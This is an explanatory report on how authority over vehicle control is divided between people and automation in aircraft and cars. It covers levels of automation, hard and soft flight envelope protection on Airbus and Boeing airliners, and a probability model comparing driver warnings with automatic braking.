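# Mutual control, shared control and delegation: how people and automation check each other in aircraft and cars

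## Two ways to lose control: a machine nobody can stop and a person nothing can stop

Many cars and most airliners have automation that can steer, brake or change pitch without input from the driver or pilot. Because the person and the automation can both control the vehicle, its designer must decide how much each may do and whether either may stop the other. Engineers and psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, under names such as human–machine cooperation and shared control, and they still disagree.

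A lane change shows the difficulty. A driver on a motorway checks the mirror, sees nothing and starts to turn the wheel, but a rear sensor has detected a car in the blind spot. If the vehicle simply follows the driver's steering, it will hit that car. Now suppose that the next lane is empty, that the sensor has registered a reflection from the crash barrier as a vehicle, and that the driver is turning because a lorry has stopped directly ahead. In this case, it is dangerous for the vehicle to resist the driver's steering. The sensor signal and the wheel movement are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to determine whether the vehicle should resist.

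Itoh and Inagaki (2012), in *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change*, addressed the driver's mistakes. They compared several kinds of help, including an audible alert and a steering wheel that becomes harder to turn in the dangerous direction. Akita, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2009), in *Lane Change Decision Aide System considering Recognition Reliability of Sensor*, addressed the sensor's mistakes. They started from the premise that no sensor reads a real road perfectly, that a false or missing alarm can itself create a dangerous situation, and that drivers who lose trust in a system stop using it.

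### Control, authority and the layers of a task

*Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) proposes that an agent has control when it can influence a situation strongly enough that the situation develops towards, or stays within, what the agent prefers. In the paper's example, a person carrying a small table across a room controls the table's movement. A little wagon that takes part of the load helps but has no control. A robot that senses obstacles and keeps the table clear of them shares control with the person, because it affects where the table goes.

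Authority is the power a design gives the person or the machine to make its action take effect, even against the other's action. Flemisch and colleagues treat it as a precondition of control that must be in place before anyone acts. Someone can have authority without control. For example, a driver who has fallen asleep keeps full authority over the steering but has no control of the car. An override is an action that cancels or overpowers what the other party is doing. A driver overrides a lane-keeping system by turning harder than its motor, and an emergency braking system overrides a driver whose foot is still on the accelerator.

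It also matters what the control is *of*. Flemisch and colleagues separate three layers of a task, which differ mainly in how quickly an action has to come. The operational layer is the moment-to-moment handling of the vehicle, such as the angle of the wheel right now. The tactical layer is the choice of manoeuvre: overtake or stay behind. Planning the route belongs to the strategic layer. (They add a fourth, for communication about the cooperation itself, such as settling who will steer, and it cuts across the other three.)

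Authority can be divided differently on each layer. A driver may accept the navigation system's route, decide alone when to overtake, and share the steering with a lane keeper while overtaking. The layers also explain why conflicts over steering are hard to resolve through the steering wheel. In the lane change, the machine resists a movement of the driver's hands, but the conflict is about the manoeuvre, and the driver's reason for it (the stopped lorry, or an exit 300 metres ahead) may not be in the machine's data.

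### Four ways to divide the work

In mutual control, one party does the task while the other evaluates it and warns, suggests or resists. Hoc, Mars and colleagues (2006), in *Human-Machine Cooperation in Car Driving for Lateral Safety*, tested a simple version in which a device alerted the driver when the car strayed more than 60 centimetres from the centre of the lane. Hoc, Young and Blosseville (2009), in *Cooperation between drivers and automation*, model the driver and the automation as separate agents that pursue their own goals while trying to help with a common task, and that may interfere with each other. Mutual control is their example of helpful interference, and mutual conflict is the harmful kind.

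In shared control, the person and the machine work on the same control task at the same time. In haptic shared control, they do so through forces on a common steering wheel or stick, so each can sense and oppose what the other is doing.

Traded control means taking turns. Full control passes back and forth, and only one party acts at any moment.

In function delegation, the person and the machine divide the task rather than take turns doing all of it. The person hands the machine a bounded function, such as lane centring or keeping a distance from the car in front, and keeps doing the rest.

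Real systems mix these relations. Flemisch and colleagues describe H-Mode, a driving scheme in which the driver contributes roughly 80% of the control in the "Tight Rein" setting, about 20% in "Loose Rein" and none in "Secured Rein". Driver and machine share control within the first two settings and trade it when they move between settings. Each of the four terms therefore describes a relation that can hold at one moment on one layer, and a car can show several of them during one journey.

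### The ten levels of automation

The best-known attempt to rank all such arrangements is older than any of the systems just described. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined how much of the work of controlling remotely operated underwater vehicles with mechanical arms a human operator could leave to a computer. The table below lists the ten levels of its scale in the version published in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) and reprinted in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020). The right-hand column shows what each level leaves to the person.

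| Level | What the computer does | What the person can do before the action happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Nothing |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Nothing |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Nothing |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Nothing |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a set time | Veto |
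| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person agrees | Approve or refuse |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Choose and act |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose and act |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | Choose and act |
| 1 | Gives no help | Choose and act |

The steps between levels are unequal. Between levels 5 and 7 the person goes from having to approve an action to learning about it afterwards, while the steps from 7 to 10 change only what the person is told. At level 6 a person can veto the computer's action, but no level describes a computer that can veto a person's action, as when a driver's steering wheel stiffens during a lane change. That omission is understandable in a scheme for operators who send commands to an underwater robot, but it matters a good deal when people apply the scale to a cockpit.

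Shneiderman objects that putting human control and computer automation at opposite ends of a single line implies that every gain in automation must reduce human control. He finds the same assumption in the six levels that SAE, the engineering society, drew up for self-driving cars. An essay in Technology and Society also criticizes the SAE levels, arguing that they make a poor roadmap because they give a direction but no indication of whether the destination is desirable. Hoc, Young and Blosseville object that models like Sheridan and Verplank's divide the roles task by task, and mainly in terms of what the machine requires.

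The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2012 that the levels had been "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning. That report prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues to write their own critique a year later, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. The first two myths, according to the University of Colorado's summary, are that autonomy has a single dimension and that it comes in clearly separated levels.

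Some of this criticism is unfair to the scale's inventors. According to Shneiderman, Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected. That same year, Sheridan and his co-authors divided automation into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out), so that a designer could automate one stage heavily and another hardly at all. Shneiderman still takes this to mean that full automation is the goal, but the paper's abstract gives little support for that reading. In it, they present the model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and warn that automation changes what people do as well as replacing it. Level scales also remain in use despite the criticism. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sets out five levels for software agents, though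 it treats the level as a choice developers make rather than a by-product of the agent's capability.

### Two dimensions and two dangers

Shneiderman replaces the single line with two axes, with automation running from low to high horizontally and human control from low to high vertically. Clocks and mousetraps are low on both. Riding a bicycle or playing the piano is high in human control and low in automation, and people like it that way because they do these things to exercise a skill. Airbags are high in automation and leave no room for human control because they must fire before anybody could react, so they need extremely careful testing instead. Shneiderman wants most designs for complex and poorly understood tasks to be high on both axes, and he argues that good design can achieve this.

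Shneiderman marks two regions outside the useful ones as dangerous. *Excessive automation* is a design in which the machine can act harmfully and people lack the knowledge or the means to stop it. His leading example is the flight control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the pilots' manual did not mention. He also cites the fatal crash of a Tesla in 2016, about which US accident investigators wrote that automating something "because we can" does not necessarily make person and machine work better together. The Tesla fits the term less well, because its driver can take back control at any moment by braking or steering. Shneiderman objects that the name "Autopilot", and warnings that drivers were free to ignore, encouraged them to stop watching. People may be unable to stop a machine because it gives them no way to do so, or they may fail to stop it because they aren't watching the road,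 and these problems need very different fixes.

*Excessive human control* is a design that lets a person make a deadly mistake that a machine could have prevented. Shneiderman treats such mistakes as design failures and lists existing safeguards against them. Some cars will not start until the driver passes a breath test for alcohol. Positive Train Control, a railway safety system, keeps train drivers from taking curves at high speed. A jet pilot can engage reverse thrust only once a strain gauge in the landing gear indicates that the aircraft is on the ground.

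Separating the two axes is an improvement, but it doesn't specify what a person high on the vertical axis controls. Shneiderman names anti-lock brakes among the rapid-action devices with high automation and low human control, and a few pages later among his examples of how a design can be high on both. Both placements make sense, but on different layers. The driver loses the fine adjustment of brake pressure to a computer on the operational layer, but gains control on the tactical layer because a car that keeps its grip can still be steered around obstacles. The trade-off between automation and control therefore holds for a particular function on a particular layer, but not for the task as a whole. Shneiderman concedes that objective measures of control and autonomy still need research, so he places cars and cameras on his diagram by judgement.

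He also rejects the idea that computers are teammates or collaborators, so he disagrees with Hoc, Young and Blosseville, who describe two cooperating agents. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, describes the dispute as unsettled and takes a middle position, accepting collaboration as long as people keep the leading role and ultimate authority.

### Failing to act, and acting wrongly

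"Human error" covers two different things, and a machine needs different powers to deal with each. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, sorts a driver's possible actions at any moment into those the situation requires, those it allows, and those it rules out. An error of omission is a failure to choose or carry out a required action, such as braking when the car ahead slows. An error of commission is choosing and carrying out an action that the situation rules out, such as steering into an occupied lane.

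A machine corrects an error of omission by taking an action that nobody is taking, and an error of commission by stopping an action that somebody is taking, usually on purpose. Stopping an action is more intrusive and causes open conflict far more often, since a driver who has not noticed the car ahead slowing has no contrary intention for automatic braking to override. Among Shneiderman's examples, the alcohol interlock and the reverse-thrust lock prevent errors of commission, while a collision avoidance system that slows the car behind a slower one makes up for an omission.

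A machine should not interfere with actions in the middle class, those that are merely allowable, such as moving into a tight but adequate gap in the next lane. Whether it can tell a tight gap from an inadequate one depends on its sensors. Inagaki's scheme assumes technology that can interpret both the traffic and the driver's behaviour, though he grants that the interpretation can be wrong. The machine can then make the same two kinds of error. A blind-spot system commits an error of omission if it gives no warning of a hidden car, and an error of commission if it resists a turn into an empty lane.

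A car with an attentive driver and a good sensor belongs in Shneiderman's top right corner because it scores high on both axes, but when the driver turns the wheel and the motor pushes back, one of them still has to give way. A warning leaves the decision with the driver. So does added resistance, though the driver has to use some force to overcome it (*soft protection*). A block that no force can overcome takes the decision away (*hard protection*). How the machine intervenes also affects whether people will accept it. In an experiment on mismatches between a driver's intent and the traffic, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, in *Support by Warning or by Action*, found that participants accepted a system that acted on its own initiative, provided that it could not take them by surprise. Designers, regulators and researchers therefore disagree about both who should prevail when person and machine conflict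 and by what means.

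## The view that a person must always have the last word

Some people think the person should prevail every time. They accept automation, and Shneiderman, for one, wants a great deal of it. But they object to a machine that can block a command when nobody on board can override the machine.

The fullest early statement of the view comes from aviation, in Charles Billings's *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). In 1989 the Air Transport Association, which represented US airlines, had complained that the industry had no "scientifically based philosophy of automation" for deciding which tasks belong to the pilot and which to the machine. Billings set out to supply one. He worked at NASA's Ames Research Center and had by then spent 35 years studying and working with pilots, air traffic controllers and manufacturers.

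### From responsibility to command

Billings starts from US regulations, which hold the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the flight and grant the pilot almost unlimited authority to meet that responsibility. He derives a series of principles from this, beginning with the principle that the human operator must be in command. The operator must also be involved, because nobody can command an operation they have lost touch with. Involvement requires information about the flight and about what the automation is doing. Because automation can fail, the operator must be able to monitor it. Monitoring works only if the automation is predictable, since a pilot often spots a fault by noticing that the aircraft isn't behaving as it normally does.

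Two more principles are that the automation must also be able to monitor the human, who is fallible too, and that each side needs information about the purpose of the other's actions, because it cannot judge them otherwise.

The argument from responsibility is that whoever is held responsible for a crash must be able to prevent it. Billings concludes that automation must never be able to "subvert the exercise of the human operator's responsibilities", and he calls automation that oversteps its authority insubordinate. His example is an electronic engine controller that cut an engine back to idle when it detected that the engine was turning too fast, even if the aircraft's other engines were not running. The crew could not disable this function. A pilot with one working engine left might well choose to damage it rather than lose its thrust.

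Billings argues that a hard limit moves command from the pilot to the designer, while the responsibility stays with the pilot. But this argument depends on who is legally responsible. If the manufacturer were legally responsible for the flight, the same reasoning would give the manufacturer the authority. The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, has asked whether responsibility is shifting from the pilot to the engineer or the company. The view that a person must always have the last word therefore needs a second argument that would still hold if the law changed.

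### Situations the designer did not foresee

One argument for this view is that the pilot can see the actual situation, while the designer set the limits years earlier for situations the designer could imagine. Billings credits people with three abilities that he thought computers might never match: picking out a signal from noise, reasoning under uncertainty, and forming abstract concepts. People can therefore cope with failures that nobody planned for, such as the catastrophic engine failure on a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City and the cargo door failure on a United 747, both in 1989.

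Those accidents are a good reason to keep a capable person in the cockpit, but they are weaker evidence about limits, because neither crew was struggling against a protection system. Billings gives more direct cases, including the crew of an advanced wide-body airliner who had to bank abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision. Several other crews exceeded the legal limits on g-load (the force of a manoeuvre, measured in multiples of gravity). Nearly all of those crews recovered their aircraft, though with damage, and Billings argues that hard limits would have made such manoeuvres impossible. That depends on where the limit is set. A hard limit at 60 degrees of bank would have allowed the 50-degree turn, so that case is stronger evidence against tight limits than against hard limits in general.

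In 1985 a China Airlines 747 lost more than 30,000 feet in a dive after an engine failure, and the crew recovered with control inputs that went beyond the aircraft's normal limits. The airframe was substantially damaged, but there were only a few injuries. Young, Stanton and Harris argue in *Driving automation* that the pilot could not have recovered with hard protection, though they concede that an Airbus system might have prevented the dive. The crew's override may have saved the aircraft, but Billings cites the same flight because, before the dive, the crew missed several clearly visible signs that the autopilot was working at the limit of what it could correct.

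Young and colleagues also give a hypothetical driving example, involving a system that prevents a car from exceeding the speed limit. A driver is halfway past a slow vehicle when another car appears from the opposite direction. Accelerating briefly beyond the limit may be the safest way out, but the system prevents it. They cite an estimate by the system's proponents that it could prevent up to 37% of injury accidents, and object that such estimates leave out any crashes the limiter itself would cause. The objection is fair, but nobody can tell from a hypothetical scenario how many such crashes there would be.

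### Boeing's soft limits

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers that move the control surfaces, so a designer can program the computers to disregard a command. Airbus does this with protections that prevent the aircraft from exceeding critical limits in the normal control mode, as Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) explains. Boeing chose soft protection, which the pilot can override, for its 777.

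According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics bubble of protection* (1999), a 777 pilot approaching a limit gets visual and audible warnings, and the controls become heavier. If the pilot banks too steeply, an actuator pushes back through the control wheel. If the aircraft gets too slow, the pilot has to pull harder on the control column to keep raising the nose. The pilot can still exceed the limit by overcoming the added force. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull more than 2.5 g, and even 5 g if necessary. Captain Ron Rogers of the pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, acknowledged that pulling more than 3.8 g may compromise the structure, but said that hitting the mountain would be worse.

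The advantage of this design is that the pilot overrides a limit by making the usual control movement with more force. The pilot doesn't have to find a switch or remember a procedure, and the extra force makes it hard to exceed a limit by accident. Billings reports that on the Airbus A320, by contrast, a pilot in ordinary flight could exceed a protected limit only by turning off parts of the flight control computers.

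According to Billings, the choice between hard and soft limits first arose with fighter aircraft. The American F-16 had hard limits, while the Soviet MiG-29 and Su-27 let the pilot go further but handled worse the closer they came to their limits. The chief test pilot at Mikoyan, which designed the MiG-29, said the softer approach took more work and made fuller use of the pilot's intellect and initiative, but admitted that an air force would not necessarily prefer it.

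Accident records do not show which approach is safer. Young and colleagues reviewed about 20 years of accidents that destroyed modern airliners, and classed six Airbus accidents and three Boeing accidents as related to automation. They note that the count does not adjust for the number of aircraft or flights. The count is also a poor test of soft limits, because the Boeing accidents involved 757s and 767s, which lack the 777's fly-by-wire controls, and because they describe envelope protection blocking what the crew wanted to do in only one of the six Airbus accidents, a heavy landing at Bilbao in 2001.

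### Japan's guidelines for cars

Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, a joint effort by government, industry and universities that began in 1991, applied the same view to cars. It assumes that the driver is always in charge and that the machine only assists, which fits the demand in the Convention on Road Traffic that drivers keep their vehicles under control. Inagaki lists six of the project's guidelines, which date from 1996–2000:

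1. The system acts in line with the driver's intent.
2. It helps the driver to drive safely and steadily.
3. The driver monitors the system while it is acting.
4. It does not cause overconfidence or excessive trust.
5. The driver can intervene and override it while it is acting.
6. It hands control over smoothly when a situation goes beyond its range.

The fifth guideline gives the driver the last word, but it allows a car to brake before the driver does, provided that the driver can then overrule it. Read literally, the first guideline would forbid even a steering wheel that stiffens during a dangerous lane change, because the driver intends to change lanes.

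Billings discusses a stronger kind of command, *management by consent*, in which the machine waits for approval before it starts each new phase of a task. Under this arrangement, an A320 would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Billings likes it because it keeps pilots involved, but he admits that nobody yet knew how to keep them from consenting automatically.

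### What a usable override needs

A right to override is of little use unless the person knows that the automated function exists and can override it in the moment. According to Shneiderman, the 737 MAX manual left out the new flight control software, and pilots had no training in switching to manual override. Even with a complete manual, a crew may not have learned enough from it. Dave McKenney, a United Airlines captain who directed the union's pilot training programmes, told a Flight Safety Foundation audience that pilots keep the ultimate responsibility but that not all crews have adequate training for these systems.

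The person also has to notice when the function is acting and when it has stopped. Billings therefore says that control automation should never fail silently. If an autopilot quits in steady flight, nothing changes at first, and for a while nobody is flying the aircraft. Most aircraft therefore announce the disconnection with both a light and a sound. Noticing gets harder as the automation does more. Amy Pritchett, a professor who studies how people work with automation, argued at the Volpe Center, a US transport research centre, that powerful systems move people away from the core work of flying, although those people still have to recognise when to step in.

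A driver may also have too little time to override the car. Automatic emergency braking is over within a few seconds, and Inagaki considers it unrealistic to expect a driver in that time to watch what the car was doing, decide that it was wrong, choose to intervene and do so. The fifth Japanese guideline may therefore not protect the driver in practice during emergency braking. Young and colleagues reject an override switch for the speed limiter because reaching for it would lengthen the driver's reaction time.

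Finally, the person's action must be strong enough to override the machine's. The 777 pilot can override the automation, but the crew with the engine controller had no way to lock it out. The speed limiter could have allowed an override too, with an accelerator pedal that stiffens above the limit but gives way to a harder push. Young and colleagues report that its developers rejected that design because drivers could override it.

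### Tools or teammates

The same concern with responsibility leads Shneiderman to insist that computers are not teammates. He is arguing against researchers such as Johnson and colleagues, who in 2014 described machines as partners in a joint activity. In *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that people who depend on automation must be able to anticipate what it will do, because they, not the machine, are responsible. He wants designers to build "supertools", such as digital cameras, which contain a good deal of AI but still let users take the pictures they want. He also thinks designers who drop the teammate metaphor will make better use of what computers have and people lack, such as advanced sensors and powerful motors.

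Researchers on human–machine cooperation draw a different lesson from the same failures. Young and colleagues, writing before Shneiderman, blame automation that has a lot of power and gives little feedback. Human crews avoid this problem by talking to each other, which airlines train them to do through crew resource management. They propose designing automation to communicate what it is doing as a good co-pilot would. Pritchett likewise argues for interdependent systems that coordinate the roles of person and machine instead of dividing functions between them, according to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*. She also stresses that the pilot remains legally responsible however much automation is in use.

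Much of the disagreement is about the word "teammate", since a teammate need not be an equal. Young and colleagues generally favour soft protection for driving, and Billings, in a later book, hoped that human-centred automation would make the relationship between people and machines more cooperative. The substantive disagreement is over whether automation should adapt to each driver. Young and colleagues want it to adjust its style, as a sensitive human colleague would. But a machine that behaves differently with different people, or with the same person on different days, is harder to predict, and both Shneiderman and Billings think a person who is responsible for a machine needs to be able to predict what it will do.

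### When the person is late, mistaken or incapacitated

The main objection to this view is that the person with the last word may use it badly or not at all. Billings himself calls human error the dominant cause of aircraft accidents. Inagaki adds that a warning fails if the driver is distracted, has too little time, or dismisses it for a plausible but wrong reason. According to African Pilot (2026), loss of control in flight became the leading contributor to airline deaths worldwide between 2019 and 2024, and such events often develop too quickly for crews to diagnose them. That category includes system malfunctions as well as pilots' wrong control inputs, so it is not evidence of human failure alone.

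One reply from defenders of the view is that accident statistics are lopsided, because they record the flights on which people failed and leave out those on which people corrected a problem. The FAA presentation makes the related point that pilots and controllers regularly reduce risk. This is plausible, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it without a count of such corrections.

Billings replies, more practically, that the machine should check the person, as his principles require. It can ask for confirmation before carrying out an action. Pilots of twin-engined airliners have at least twice shut the fuel valves to both engines. Doing this in flight is almost certainly a mistake, and a request for confirmation could catch it while leaving the decision to the pilot. Shneiderman goes further and accepts full automation where nobody has time to act, as with airbags.

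These replies deal reasonably well with a late or absent person, since a car that brakes for a driver who has fainted isn't overruling anyone. They also deal with slips, because a request for confirmation or a heavier control gives the person a chance to reconsider. They help much less when someone is wrong and determined. Young and colleagues describe a pilot who gets a collision warning and pulls back hard in panic without adding thrust, which would soon stall the aircraft. Soft limits are designed on the assumption that a pilot who pulls hard intends to exceed the limit, but a panicking pilot pulls hard too. Billings leaves room for exceptions in such cases by telling designers not to remove the pilot's authority to exceed limits "without truly compelling reasons", but he doesn't specify what would count as a compelling reason.

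## The view that a machine must sometimes block or replace a person's action

Billings allowed for compelling exceptions to the pilot's authority but did not name any. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, describe two cases, in which a driver fails to brake or starts to change lanes into the path of another car. They think that whether the human should have final authority depends on the circumstances, and that a machine may have to take over briefly without a human command when safety is at stake.

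Inagaki and Sheridan also respond to Billings's argument that a person who answers for a crash must have the power to prevent it. Authority is little use to someone who has no time to exercise it, and they think it unwise to blame such a person merely because the design gave them all the authority. A driver can fail to see a hazard, misread it, or fail to foresee its consequences, and may act too late even after getting all of that right.

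### Hard and soft protection

A person can override *soft protection*, like the 777's, with extra force or a deliberate action. *Hard protection* allows no override while it is active, and it may replace a dangerous input as well as block it. A car with hard protection might stop responding to the steering wheel for a moment.

Hard protection causes little argument where stopping is safe. Positive Train Control enforces speed limits in curves, where the railway knows each safe speed in advance. If the equipment brakes by mistake, the train is usually just late. An alcohol interlock acts before the car moves. A false reading strands a sober driver, which is usually a nuisance but could be much worse for someone trying to reach a hospital.

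An aircraft in flight can't stop. A protection that blocks one action there has to leave the pilot with another that works.

### Airbus's flight envelope protection

The pilot of a modern Airbus flies by wire with a sidestick. *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes the A330's system. The computers have several modes, called laws, and use *normal law* when everything is working. In normal flight under this law, a given pull or push on the stick commands the same load factor, or g-load, at any speed. If the pilot lets the stick return to neutral, the computers hold 1 g and adjust the trim, so the aircraft stays level even when its speed changes.

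The computers also limit what the stick can command. They prevent the nose from rising more than 30 degrees or dropping more than 15. If the pilot banks beyond 33 degrees and releases the stick, the aircraft rolls back to 33 degrees. Even full stick produces no more than 67 degrees of bank. Above the maximum operating speed, the computers weaken the pilot's nose-down commands and add a constant nose-up command.

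Protection against a stall takes priority over all the others. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, becomes too large. BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), by Germany's air accident investigators, explains the mechanism on the smaller A321. When the angle reaches a threshold called alpha-prot, the stick commands an angle of attack instead of a load factor. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft returns to the threshold angle. If the pilot pulls fully back, the angle rises only to a somewhat higher limit called alpha-max. On the A330, the engines may also go to full power automatically.

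All of this depends on working computers and sensors. As they fail, the A330 moves from normal law to *alternate law*, which has two versions, and finally to *direct law*, in which the stick moves the control surfaces directly.

| Protection | Normal law | Alternate law 1 | Alternate law 2 | Direct law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load factor | Active | Active | Active | Lost |
| Bank angle | Active | Active | Lost | Lost |
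| Pitch angle | Active | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| High speed | Active | Changed | Changed or lost | Lost |
| Angle of attack | Active | Changed | Changed or lost | Lost |

The change to angle-of-attack protection in alternate law is serious because the aircraft no longer has automatic stall protection, so the pilots have to recover from a stall themselves. The computers still push the nose down at low speed, and the crew still hears a stall warning.

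Airbus (2023) states that the normal-law protections survive any single system failure, but SKYbrary lists several single faults that put an A330 into alternate law, including one in an elevator, the surface that controls pitch. Losing both engines also puts the aircraft into alternate law. Pilots can therefore lose protections during the emergencies in which they are busiest, although a computer without reliable data could not calculate the limits reliably.

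### What a hard limit gives the pilot and what it costs

Besides guarding against pilots' mistakes, these limits let a pilot who has to climb away from a mountain pull the stick fully back at once, without feeling for the point at which the wing stalls or the structure breaks. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014), which sets extra requirements for the Airbus A350, notes that pilots who are used to such a system may feel freer to make full stick movements because they know it will protect the structure.

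The drawback is that the pilot can't exceed the limit even when doing so would be less dangerous than staying within it. In much of its flight envelope, a conventional airliner can manoeuvre hard enough to exceed its design loads. The FAA acknowledges that some pilots have become used to having this extra capacity for extreme emergencies, such as avoiding a collision. It still found no safety reason to prohibit the A350's design, but required that the load-factor limit be at least 2.5 g with the flaps and other high-lift devices retracted, or 2 g with them extended. Near the mountain, an Airbus pilot can reach the permitted maximum quickly, while a 777 pilot can pull past 2.5 g at the risk of damaging the airframe. Which pilot has the better chance depends on how fast each reaches 2.5 g and whether 2.5 g is enough.

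The A330's bank limit allows the 50-degree turn that Billings cited, but it drops to 45 degrees when the aircraft is flying too fast or at too high an angle of attack.

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2023), for the Airbus A321neo XLR, does not specify whether a pilot can override a protection. It requires that protections not interfere with emergency manoeuvres or hinder recovery if the aircraft exceeds its limits anyway. The FAA received one comment, from the Air Line Pilots Association, which supported the conditions.

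The evidence suggests that envelope protection saves aircraft, but it is not conclusive. Airbus claims an 89% reduction in loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. This is the manufacturer's own figure, and newer airliners have also improved in many other ways. Airbus counts the Boeing 777 and 787 among the aircraft with such protection, so the figure can't show that hard limits work better than soft ones.

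In July 2012 an Air France A321 lost speed on its approach to Paris, and nobody noticed before the angle-of-attack protection came on. *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection on Approach* (2014), a report by the French accident investigation agency BEA, records no damage. The crew might have caught the error a few seconds later, but the protection did not depend on that.

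The landing of US Airways flight 1549 on the Hudson River in 2009 is more ambiguous. Just before touchdown, the captain pulled back on the stick to raise the nose and soften the impact. According to FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the angle-of-attack protection inhibited this manoeuvre. The protection may have made the landing harder, but it may also have kept a slow aircraft from stalling just above the water. In the findings reproduced by the FAA (2025), the investigators do not recommend removing the limit. They conclude that pilots would better understand the aircraft's response if their training covered how the protection can weaken their stick inputs.

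### A model of warning against automatic action

An aircraft's stall protection mainly has to measure one angle, while a car's computer has to assess both the traffic and the driver. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that if the computer could always identify the right action, it would be almost obvious that it should be allowed to act, because warnings can fail. They built a probability model to test how far that conclusion holds when the computer makes mistakes.

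Their first case is a driver who fails to brake. The model uses these symbols:

- U means that the traffic situation is unsafe, and S that it is safe.
- A means that the driver is taking action, here by braking, and NA that the driver is taking no action.
- Quotation marks show the computer's judgement, so "U" means that the computer judges the situation unsafe.
- IA means that the driver initiates the action after a warning.
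- P(x|y) is the probability of x when y is true. P("U"|U) is therefore the probability that the computer recognises a real danger, and P("U"|S) is the probability of a false alarm.

The computer first checks the traffic for danger. If it finds any, it checks whether the driver is braking. If it finds that the driver is not, it either warns the driver or applies the brakes. The model assumes that the warning and the brakes themselves work properly.

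When the situation is unsafe and the driver is doing nothing, a warning prevents the accident with probability

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning).

Automatic braking prevents it with probability

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA).

Automatic braking differs from a warning only in the last factor. It doesn't need the driver to respond, so it can never do worse at preventing this kind of accident.

Suppose, for illustration, that the computer recognises 95% of dangers and 98% of inactive drivers, and that 70% of drivers brake in time after a warning. A warning then prevents the accident with probability 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.7, or about 0.65, while automatic braking prevents it with probability 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93.

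The computer can also intervene when the driver doesn't need help. If it fails to notice that the driver is already braking, a warning may confuse the driver, while automatic braking only makes the car brake somewhat harder than expected. Inagaki and Sheridan expect this failure to be rare, since a car can easily detect whether its driver is pressing the brake pedal.

A false alarm on a safe road is more serious. If the driver is rightly doing nothing, the probability of a wrong intervention is P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA), whether the car warns or brakes. But a wrong warning mainly reduces the driver's trust, while unnecessary braking may cause a rear-end collision.

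### How harmful may a wrong braking be?

Inagaki and Sheridan don't weigh those harms against the accidents prevented. The arithmetic below is this report's extension of their work, and its figures are also invented.

Suppose the false-alarm rate, P("U"|S), is 0.001, and consider 10,000 situations in which the driver is not braking, of which one is dangerous and 9,999 are safe. Automatic braking prevents 1 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93 accidents. It also causes 9,999 × 0.001 × 0.98, or about 9.8 wrong brakings. The computer classifies 99.9% of safe situations correctly, but wrong brakings still outnumber prevented accidents by about ten to one because safe situations are so much more common than dangerous ones.

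Automatic braking can still be worthwhile despite that ratio, because most wrong brakings do far less harm than a crash. In the 10,000 situations, it prevents about 0.28 more accidents than a warning does (0.93 minus 0.65), but it produces 9.8 wrong brakings instead of 9.8 wrong warnings. If wrong warnings do no harm, automatic braking is the better choice as long as the average wrong braking does less than about 3% of the harm of a crash (0.28 ÷ 9.8).

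Suppose that some wrong brakings lead to a crash as bad as the one the system is meant to prevent, and that the rest do no harm. Automatic braking is still better than a warning if one wrong braking in 50 leads to such a crash, but the warning is better if one in 20 does.

The general formula for the break-even harm, as a fraction of the harm of a crash, is

(dangerous situations ÷ safe situations) × P("U"|U) × (1 − P(IA|warning)) ÷ P("U"|S).

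The break-even point does not depend on how well the computer recognises an inactive driver, because that ability affects prevented accidents and wrong brakings equally. If 90% of drivers responded to warnings in time instead of 70%, the break-even point would fall from 3% to about 1%. The false-alarm rate matters even more, and cutting it to a tenth would raise the break-even point to nearly 30%.

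Automatic braking has another advantage that these figures do not include. A warning must come early enough for the driver to react, but the computer can wait for more evidence before braking. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting could reduce false alarms but would make a warning less useful. If waiting cut the false-alarm rate for braking to a fifth and changed nothing else, the break-even point would be about 14%.

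The 70% response rate isn't fixed either. With these numbers, a driver hears about ten false warnings for every correct one and may well learn to ignore the warnings. That would strengthen the case for automatic braking over a warning, though it would also be a reason to distrust both. These numbers are invented, so judging the actual balance requires field results from emergency braking.

Japanese regulators limited automatic braking for a different reason. They worried that drivers would stop watching the road if the car performed every safety action for them. According to Inagaki, the pre-crash systems sold there around 2011 tightened the seat belt, warned the driver and then braked if the driver was late, but only to reduce the damage from a collision, not to avoid it. Inagaki doubts that drivers would stop paying attention because of a system that acts only in emergencies, because they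 can't use the few seconds of automatic braking for anything else and would be risking their lives on a system they have probably never seen work.

### When the driver is about to change lanes

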